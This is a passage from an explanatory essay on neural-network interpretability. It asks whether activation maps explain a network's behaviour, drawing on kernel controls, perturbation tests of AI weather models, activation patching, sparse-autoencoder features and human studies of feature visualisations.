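The near-zero background is the main evidence, because it separates the correct kernel from the wrong-equation kernel and from both random ones. An experimenter can see it without deleting any data. The background and the response to the gap are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Multiplying the random kernel by a millionth would shrink its background to 0.00000044, but it would shrink the response to the gap by the same factor, so the background should be judged relative to the response. Singh and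 colleagues' residuals of around 10⁻⁷ are impressive because the published weights are about 1, which rules out tiny weights as the cause.

The low background is partly due to the zero-sum regulariser. In the last two rows of the table, forcing the random kernel's weights to sum to zero halves its background. The result for a single random kernel could be due to chance, but we can calculate the average over all kernels whose weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The typical (root-mean-square) values are as follows.

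| Random kernels | Complete grid | Change at the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| Weights forced to sum to zero | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Restricting the kernel to a zero sum cuts the background to a third but reduces the response to the gap by only about a quarter. A random kernel with this restriction therefore produces a mark that stands out from its surroundings, and the designers chose the restriction before training began. The contrast would be even greater on a larger and smoother image, because neighbouring values would be more alike.

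For the elliptic network, the restriction accounts for the whole quiet interior. Between its sources, a solution of the elliptic equation is a straight line in space and does not change over time. Any first kernel that sums to zero turns a straight line into a constant. Tanh turns that constant into another constant, and any second kernel that sums to zero turns it into 0. The two kernels could have random weights and measure change in the wrong direction, and the map would still be blank. (The penalty only pushes the sums towards zero, so a real network might leave a small remainder.)

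A fair control for TIME would therefore use random kernels adjusted to sum to zero, rather than fully random ones. In the hyperbolic case, the correct kernel would still give a much lower background, zero against 0.21 for the example in the table. In the elliptic case, both would give the same blank interior, so the evidence of learning would have to come from the predicted sources or the kernels themselves.

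### Tests with an answer known in advance

In a more demanding test on the grid, the experimenter adds the source of −1.5 from the earlier example instead of deleting a value. This changes the correct kernel's map at one position, the opposite-way kernel's map at four, and each random kernel's map at six.

A network passes this test only if it gives a response of the right size in the right place and no response anywhere else. The zero kernel fails, and random weights would almost never pass, so checking the prediction largely serves the same purpose as an untrained control.

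Meteorologists have applied the same idea to networks that forecast the weather. They make a local change whose effect is known from theory, then examine the forecast instead of an activation map. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a vision transformer trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. Nothing in its training limited how fast a disturbance could spread, and the researchers expected a local change to affect the whole globe immediately.

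They began with an average winter atmosphere and subtracted the model's own drift at each step, so that nothing would change without a disturbance. In one experiment, they created an area of low pressure over the North Pacific without the wind that normally accompanies it. In theory, air should start to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it to the right until it blows around the low instead of into it.

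| Time | Wind | Lowest point of the pressure surface, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | −100 m |
| 1 hour | About 5 m/s, towards the low | −89 m |
| 3 hours | Up to about 10 m/s, still inward but turned clockwise | −74 m |
| 6 hours | Nearly parallel to the pressure contours | −58 m |

The timing is reasonable, since the swing of a free pendulum at that latitude takes about nine hours to rotate a quarter turn. When Hakim and Masanam placed the low on the equator, where the turning effect is zero and reverses from one side to the other, the wind turned more slowly, and in opposite directions north and south of it.

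In another experiment, areas of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic did not develop if their pressure was less than about 5 hectopascals below average, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. Setting the humidity to zero made even a strong one decay, as it should, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour.

These results are much better evidence of learned physics than a change in a map, because theory predicted a direction, an approximate time and a dependence on latitude and moisture. They are still qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively and did not run the same cases in a physics-based model, so they could not measure how accurate the responses were. The model may also have drawn on the real lows and hurricanes that appear throughout its training data, although the artificial starting states were smoother than any real day.

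Some accurate forecasting networks have failed later tests. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) compares the effect of a local disturbance in a physics-based model and two networks. In the physics-based model, a gravity wave, a ripple that travels through the air, spread out from the disturbance. SFNO produced only a weak wave, and GraphCast, a leading forecasting network from Google DeepMind, produced none.

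*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tests a longer chain of effects. The researchers corrected the temperatures, but not the winds, in the starting state of four networks. A column of air grows taller as it warms, which changes the pressure differences between places and should therefore change the wind. In the two latitude bands nearest the equator, the wind forecasts of three networks improved, but GraphCast's got worse, and the researchers don't know why.

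*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for ocean waves. Researchers tested a network at the European weather centre by placing isolated patches of swell on an otherwise calm ocean, a state far outside the training data. The swell travelled coherently across ocean basins, as wave theory predicts, and the winds raised new waves.

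A change can also cover a large area if theory predicts the response. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compares AI climate models after warming the sea surface by 2 or 4 degrees, which should warm the land more than the sea. NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close to a conventional climate model on this point, but two versions of ArchesWeather showed warming without the extra amount over land. The test conditions were well outside the training conditions of all these models, and their results differed far more than in tests on past climate.

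A test's result can depend on the size of the disturbance, as it did in the scaling tests. In a chaotic atmosphere, even a vanishingly small disturbance should grow quickly, because small-scale errors cause larger-scale ones. This is the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that two physics-based models reproduced it and that none of the AI weather models tested did. Large disturbances alone would not have revealed this failure, because the differences they produced grew exponentially for several days in both kinds of model.

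A realistic total does not show that the process behind it is realistic. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examines four recent AI weather models and finds that some contain about the right amount of energy but do not pass it realistically between large and small scales.

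## Does an activation map that responds sensibly explain the network's behaviour?

An activation map can respond in the right place and by the right amount and still not explain what the network does. People mean at least three things when they call a map explanatory. They may mean that the map contains information, so that someone could work out from its values where data are missing, for example. They may mean that later layers use that information, so that changing it would change the output. Or they may mean that a person can predict what the network will do by looking at the map.

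A map can have one of these properties without the others. The next layer gave the edge kernel a weight of zero, so the network didn't use the information the kernel produced. A network can also use information that no person could pick out, because it is spread over hundreds of maps.

Singh and colleagues tested TIME, their small network for physical equations, and found that the gap in the input data was visible in its activation map. The map therefore contained information about the gap.

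### A stripe in the map and no change in the output

TIME's output uses its last activation map, since the predicted sources are averages of that map. But averaging can remove the effect that missing data has on the map. The table applies the elliptic operator (−1, 2, −1) to six values along a rod, before and after setting the third value to zero.

| Values along the rod | Residual map | Sum of the map |
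|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 0, 6, 7, 8 | 5, −10, 5, 0 | 0 |

The gap leaves three obvious marks, but they add up to zero, so the average doesn't change. The sum of such a map depends only on the slopes at the two ends of the region, and a gap in the interior leaves those slopes alone. (This again ignores tanh.)

The missing-data test used the parabolic network, whose first kernel takes the same differences in space. Its marks at each time step therefore also cancel when averaged, provided they all fall within one averaging region. The encoder keeps two averages per time step, presumably one for each half of the rod. Singh and colleagues put the gap in the middle, so the border between the halves may have run through the marks. If it did, the predicted sources may have changed. If it didn't, they would have stayed almost the same, and the stripe would have had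 nothing to do with the prediction.

Comparing the predicted sources with and without the gap would have shown which of these happened. Erasing the stripe from the map and recomputing the sources would also have shown this.

### What can be said for the 2020 claim

The claim is more plausible if the maps are considered together with the kernels. TIME is simulatable in Lipton's sense, which for Singh and colleagues means that a modeller can reproduce the boundary conditions from the input data and the network's parameters. It is one of very few networks for which a person can calculate every map for a given image, see how each value arose, and work out the network's prediction for an image it has never processed.

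However, most of the explanation comes from the kernels. Researchers can calculate the maps from the image and the kernels, but they may not be able to work out the kernels from only the image and its maps. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the two have different roles, since they use the kernels for "interpretation" and the maps for "explanation".

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a method of picturing a network's units as unreliable if two units can have the same picture but behave differently. The definition is meant for synthetic images, but it also applies to an activation map whenever someone offers the map as a description of how a unit behaves in general. TIME's blank residual map is unreliable in this sense, because all pairs of zero-sum kernels produce it on a straight-line solution but respond differently to other images. The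 map is still an exact record of what the unit did with one image.

Lipton's other criterion, decomposability, requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning. TIME can lose this property while remaining simulatable. The variants with two or three kernels in the first layer have only 16 or 24 weights, so a person could still work through the arithmetic, but nobody could say what each kernel measured. The readable version depended on the designers choosing the right number of kernels beforehand, which they could do because they knew the equation.

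### Information that the output ignores

Nobody can follow the arithmetic in a larger network, so researchers have to change some of the information in it to test whether later layers use that information. Modgil did this in the third study of *Readable Is Not Steerable*, with 21 trained models of two-dimensional flow. Each model has an encoder, which turns a flow into activation maps, and a decoder, which produces a flow from those maps.

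Averaging each map over all positions gives a list of numbers for each flow. Modgil took the four main directions in which each model's list varied, 84 directions in all. He pushed the activations along each one and measured the decoded flow's energy and spectral shape. Spectral shape is the logarithm of the ratio of enstrophy to energy, and it is higher when more of the motion is in small eddies. Doubling the velocity everywhere multiplies both enstrophy and energy by four, so it leaves the shape unchanged.

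A direction counted as effective if a push of one standard deviation along it changed these measurements by at least 0.1 log-units, or about 10%. None of the 84 directions met this threshold, and the largest change was 0.086 log-units. Modgil later doubled the threshold.

Modgil also fitted a direction to predict spectral shape. Its predictions correlated with the true shape at 0.97 to 0.99, but pushing the activations along it barely changed the decoded flow. An untrained encoder gave a correlation of 0.96, so a high correlation does not show that the encoder was trained.

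This can happen whenever a network holds the same information twice. Suppose the encoder stores the shape in two numbers, p and q, which are equal for every real flow, and the decoder uses only q. A formula based on p predicts the shape perfectly, yet changing p alone does not change the output.

The result applies only to the directions that Modgil tried, in an exploratory part of the work. The decoder renders the flow, so it must get the flow's shape from somewhere. It may use how each map varies from place to place, which the averages leave out.

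Modgil then built models in which certain directions should work. The decoder in these models receives information by two routes. One is a code of eight numbers, and the other carries the detailed content of the flow after rescaling it to a standard strength. The overall strength can therefore reach the decoder only through the code. To find the direction that controls it, Modgil looked for the push whose effect was closest to multiplying the whole output by a constant. With y₀ for the original output, y for the output after the push, and c for the best constant, the quantity to minimise is

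J = ‖y − c y₀‖² / ‖y − y₀‖².

If the output changes from (1, 2) to (2, 4), J is 0, because the change is a pure doubling. If it changes to (2, 3), the best constant is 1.6 and J is 0.1. Without the denominator, a push that did nothing would get a perfect score. In one early version, the best direction left less than 4% of the change unexplained, compared with 31% to 59% for the direction in which the code varied most. This is a scaling test inside the network, and it links an activation to an effect on the output, which scaling the input and looking at a map can't do.

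For spectral shape, Modgil randomly distorted the copy sent through the content route. Without distortion, a formula could recover the shape from that route's input with an R² of 0.97, but the matching direction in the code did not control shape. With mild distortion, R² fell to 0.61 and a direction in the code did control it. Modgil suggests that the decoder takes the shape from whichever route is more reliable.

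In the final test on new data, all five newly trained models had a working direction for strength, but only three had one for shape. Modgil had set a target of four in advance. The design also raised the rendering error to about 2.2 times that of a comparable autoencoder. Information about shape was available in every version, so no one could have used its presence to predict which version's code would control the output.

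### Strong activations that lower the score

Even when the output depends on a map, the map's brightness doesn't show whether the map raises or lowers the output. The effect also depends on how later layers use the map.

| Map | Total activation | Change in the class score per unit | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The brightest activation map can count against a network's answer while the dimmest provides all the support for it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much internal units of the image classifier ResNet-50 contributed to its answers, using a version of integrated gradients. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so the maps can't show which units oppose an answer. In every layer they examined, contributions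 were concentrated in fewer maps than activations were. Many maps therefore responded to a photograph without mattering much to its classification.

Contributions calculated from gradients are estimates, so Melander and colleagues also switched maps off. They used 50,000 photographs to find groups of maps that tended to contribute together and groups that tended to be active together. For the class "black widow", switching off the 2% of maps identified from the two most relevant contribution groups greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the classes they sampled, groups based on contributions were a better guide to which maps to switch off than groups based on activations.

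Researchers can also replace an activation instead of removing it, a method called activation patching. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on a vision transformer that identifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran the network on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and saved the output of one module in its first block. Then they ran the network on a recording of rain and inserted the saved output at the same point. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third block also changed the answer.

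This is direct evidence that the output depends on those modules, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible, because patching replaces everything the module computed. The choice of replacement also affects the result, much as the fill value does for missing data. Cirillo and colleagues list the usual choices as zeros, the average activation over a dataset, and the activation from another input. Zeros could put the later layers in a state that no real input would produce.

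### Raising and lowering a single feature

A more precise intervention has to target smaller parts of the network. But single units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. They usually interpret a feature with an activation overlay, which highlights where the feature is active in the photographs that activate it most strongly.

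Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, argue that overlays are often ambiguous. Two features can be active in the same patches of the same photographs, with one representing the presence of a pattern and the other its density. They therefore change the strength of one feature and look at the result. If z is the feature's strength in a patch and w is its direction, the new activation is

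h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w.

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 3 triples it. A separate decoder turns the edited activations back into a picture. In one example, the overlays suggested that a feature had to do with pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's position or a bird in flight. Raising the feature made the tail whiter, which favours the colour interpretation.

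To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues chose 1000 features and, for each one, five pairs of similar photographs that activated it very differently. They gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, some evidence about the feature and asked it to pick the photograph in each pair with the higher activation. The table gives its accuracy for features of DINOv3, a vision transformer; guessing would give 50%.

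| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs with overlays | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Reconstructions raised accuracy by one or two percentage points for birds and cars, where the differences between categories are subtle, but lowered it on ImageNet. Adding photographs that barely activated the feature helped more on all three datasets. Since the evaluator was an AI model, the experiment doesn't show how much people would benefit.

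The interventions were also imprecise. Gu and colleagues found that their edits moved the intended feature in the intended direction 87.0% of the time for features of the transformer's summary token, which combines information from the whole image, but only 64.4% of the time for features of single patches. Some reconstructions may therefore show the effect of something other than the chosen feature. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only what a feature represents. To find out whether a classifier's answer depends on that feature, researchers would have to measure the answer separately.

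### A large model of fluids

In physics, researchers can compare a network's features with quantities they can calculate, a check that photographs don't allow. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) tried this in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* with Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that the research group Polymathic AI trained on simulations of nineteen kinds of physical system. They trained a sparse autoencoder to turn the 2,816 activations of one layer in the middle of the model into 22,528 features.

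They then ran Walrus on a simple shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. They added up a feature's activation over the whole flow at each time step, then used a rank correlation to measure whether this total rose and fell with the flow's enstrophy. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85. To find out what chance could produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and set the significance threshold at 0.30.

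About 10% of the features passed, or more than 2000. (A figure caption gives 6%, which would still be over 1000.) Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy does little to identify the features that matter.

The threshold may also have been too low. Without forcing, enstrophy in a flow of this kind tends to fall over time. Two quantities that fall at every step have a rank correlation of 1, even if they are otherwise unrelated, and shuffling removes this shared trend. A feature that merely tracked time could therefore pass. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used the rate of change of enstrophy instead, the best correlation was 0.50, barely above that test's threshold of 0.48.

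Maps of where the features were active did not show that they had consistent roles. At an early time step, one feature was active in the same vertical bands of fluid in two simulations with different physical settings, but the similarity disappeared in later snapshots. Vortices of similar shape did not reliably activate the same features, and a feature's pattern could change completely from one time step to the next. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether this instability came from Walrus, from the sparse autoencoder, or from looking at only one layer.

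The Walrus study also did not change any features, so it doesn't show which ones the model uses. Walrus's predictions one step ahead looked identical to the simulation, although they contained too much fine detail. Its outputs are accurate and thousands of its internal signals follow a physical quantity, but nobody can yet explain how the signals relate to the outputs. In TIME, a person could work out that relationship by reading a few kernels.

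### Can people predict a unit's response from pictures?

For networks too large to simulate by hand, a weaker standard is whether pictures help people predict what a unit will do. Several experiments have measured this by showing participants either photographs that strongly activate a unit or synthetic images generated to do so, rather than raw activation maps. The participants had to predict the average of one activation map over all positions.

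*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports two laboratory experiments, with 10 and 23 participants. Participants studied images that activate a particular map of the classifier Inception V1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, they were right 82% of the time after studying synthetic images and 92% after studying natural photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In the second experiment, specialists did no better than lay people.

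These high scores come from an easy version of the problem. Of the two new photographs, the researchers chose one that activated the map about as strongly as any photograph could and one that activated it about as weakly. A person might choose correctly with only a vague idea of what the map detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example where the weakly activating images rule out corn, so a participant can reject the photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. It proposes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. People should then score 50% if the task measures only understanding of the feature.

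In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task that closely resembles a gap test. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. The researchers had tried the square in every position and used the two that left the activation highest and lowest. They recruited 323 people online and collected more than 12,000 answers.

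| Pictures shown beforehand | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 68% |
| Natural photographs, alone or in other forms | 92% | 66–67% |

Synthetic images raised accuracy by only eight percentage points compared with showing no pictures, and the other kinds of picture helped about as much. Two simple rules that use no information about the unit reached 63%: choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered, and choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area. The experiment's designers, who knew exactly what the task was, did only slightly better than the online participants.

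The fixed size of the square may explain part of the low score, since it can't cover exactly the part of the picture that matters. People also did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Even so, most people who had studied the images that activate a unit most strongly could not reliably predict which square would affect the unit more.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the same task to evaluate a newer method of generating synthetic images, and suggests repeating it with directions in a layer instead of single units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine models in a similar experiment and found that more parameters or training data did not make models easier for people to predict. The newest models seemed harder to predict than older ones.

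### Pictures that mislead

People could also make confident predictions from a picture that is simply wrong. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by modifying Inception V1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs, while the synthetic image generated for it showed a doughnut. Their circuit takes the activations of an existing feather unit F and an existing doughnut unit D. It adds a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant k, the new unit A can be written as

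A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

When k = 100, a photograph of a feather with F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1 gives a first term of ReLU(−100) = 0 and a second term of 8, so A behaves like the feather unit. A synthetic image with F = 1, D = 12 and E = 0 gives a first term of 12 and a second term of ReLU(−99) = 0, so A behaves like the doughnut unit. The method for generating synthetic images starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph, so it reveals only the doughnut behaviour.

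When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, ResNet-50, they added units that don't activate for natural photographs. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same synthetic image, and accuracy didn't change.

These results concern synthetic images. Unit A's raw activation map for a photograph of a feather would still correctly show a response to the feather. But a similar problem could affect scaling and gap tests in large networks, because a picture multiplied by 1000 or missing a wide band is also unlike ordinary input. The activation maps would accurately record how the network processed the altered picture, which may not be how it processes normal ones. TIME's encoder has too few weights for such an elaborate switch, although saturated tanh units can also make it behave differently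 on a scaled image.

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for such differences in an unmodified Inception V1. For each class, they compared the activations caused by a synthetic image with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes. The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A synthetic image of a cat therefore activates the "cat" unit at the end, but mostly through a different path than a photograph of a cat does.

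They then proved that refining the pictures alone cannot guarantee reliable predictions. Someone who knows exactly which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, may still not know its activations for inputs in between. For example, between 0 and 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so the same pictures would fit both. But at x = 0.7, the first is 0.7, which is closer to the maximum, and the second is about 0.03, which is closer to the minimum.

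The theorem covers neural networks in general, and the researchers proved similar results for much simpler functions. It rules out a guarantee but still allows some benefit, and people scored well above chance with synthetic images in the easier of the two tasks. A guarantee requires detailed knowledge of the function from another source, such as knowing that it is a straight line in one variable. TIME's published kernels provide such knowledge, but its activation maps alone do not.
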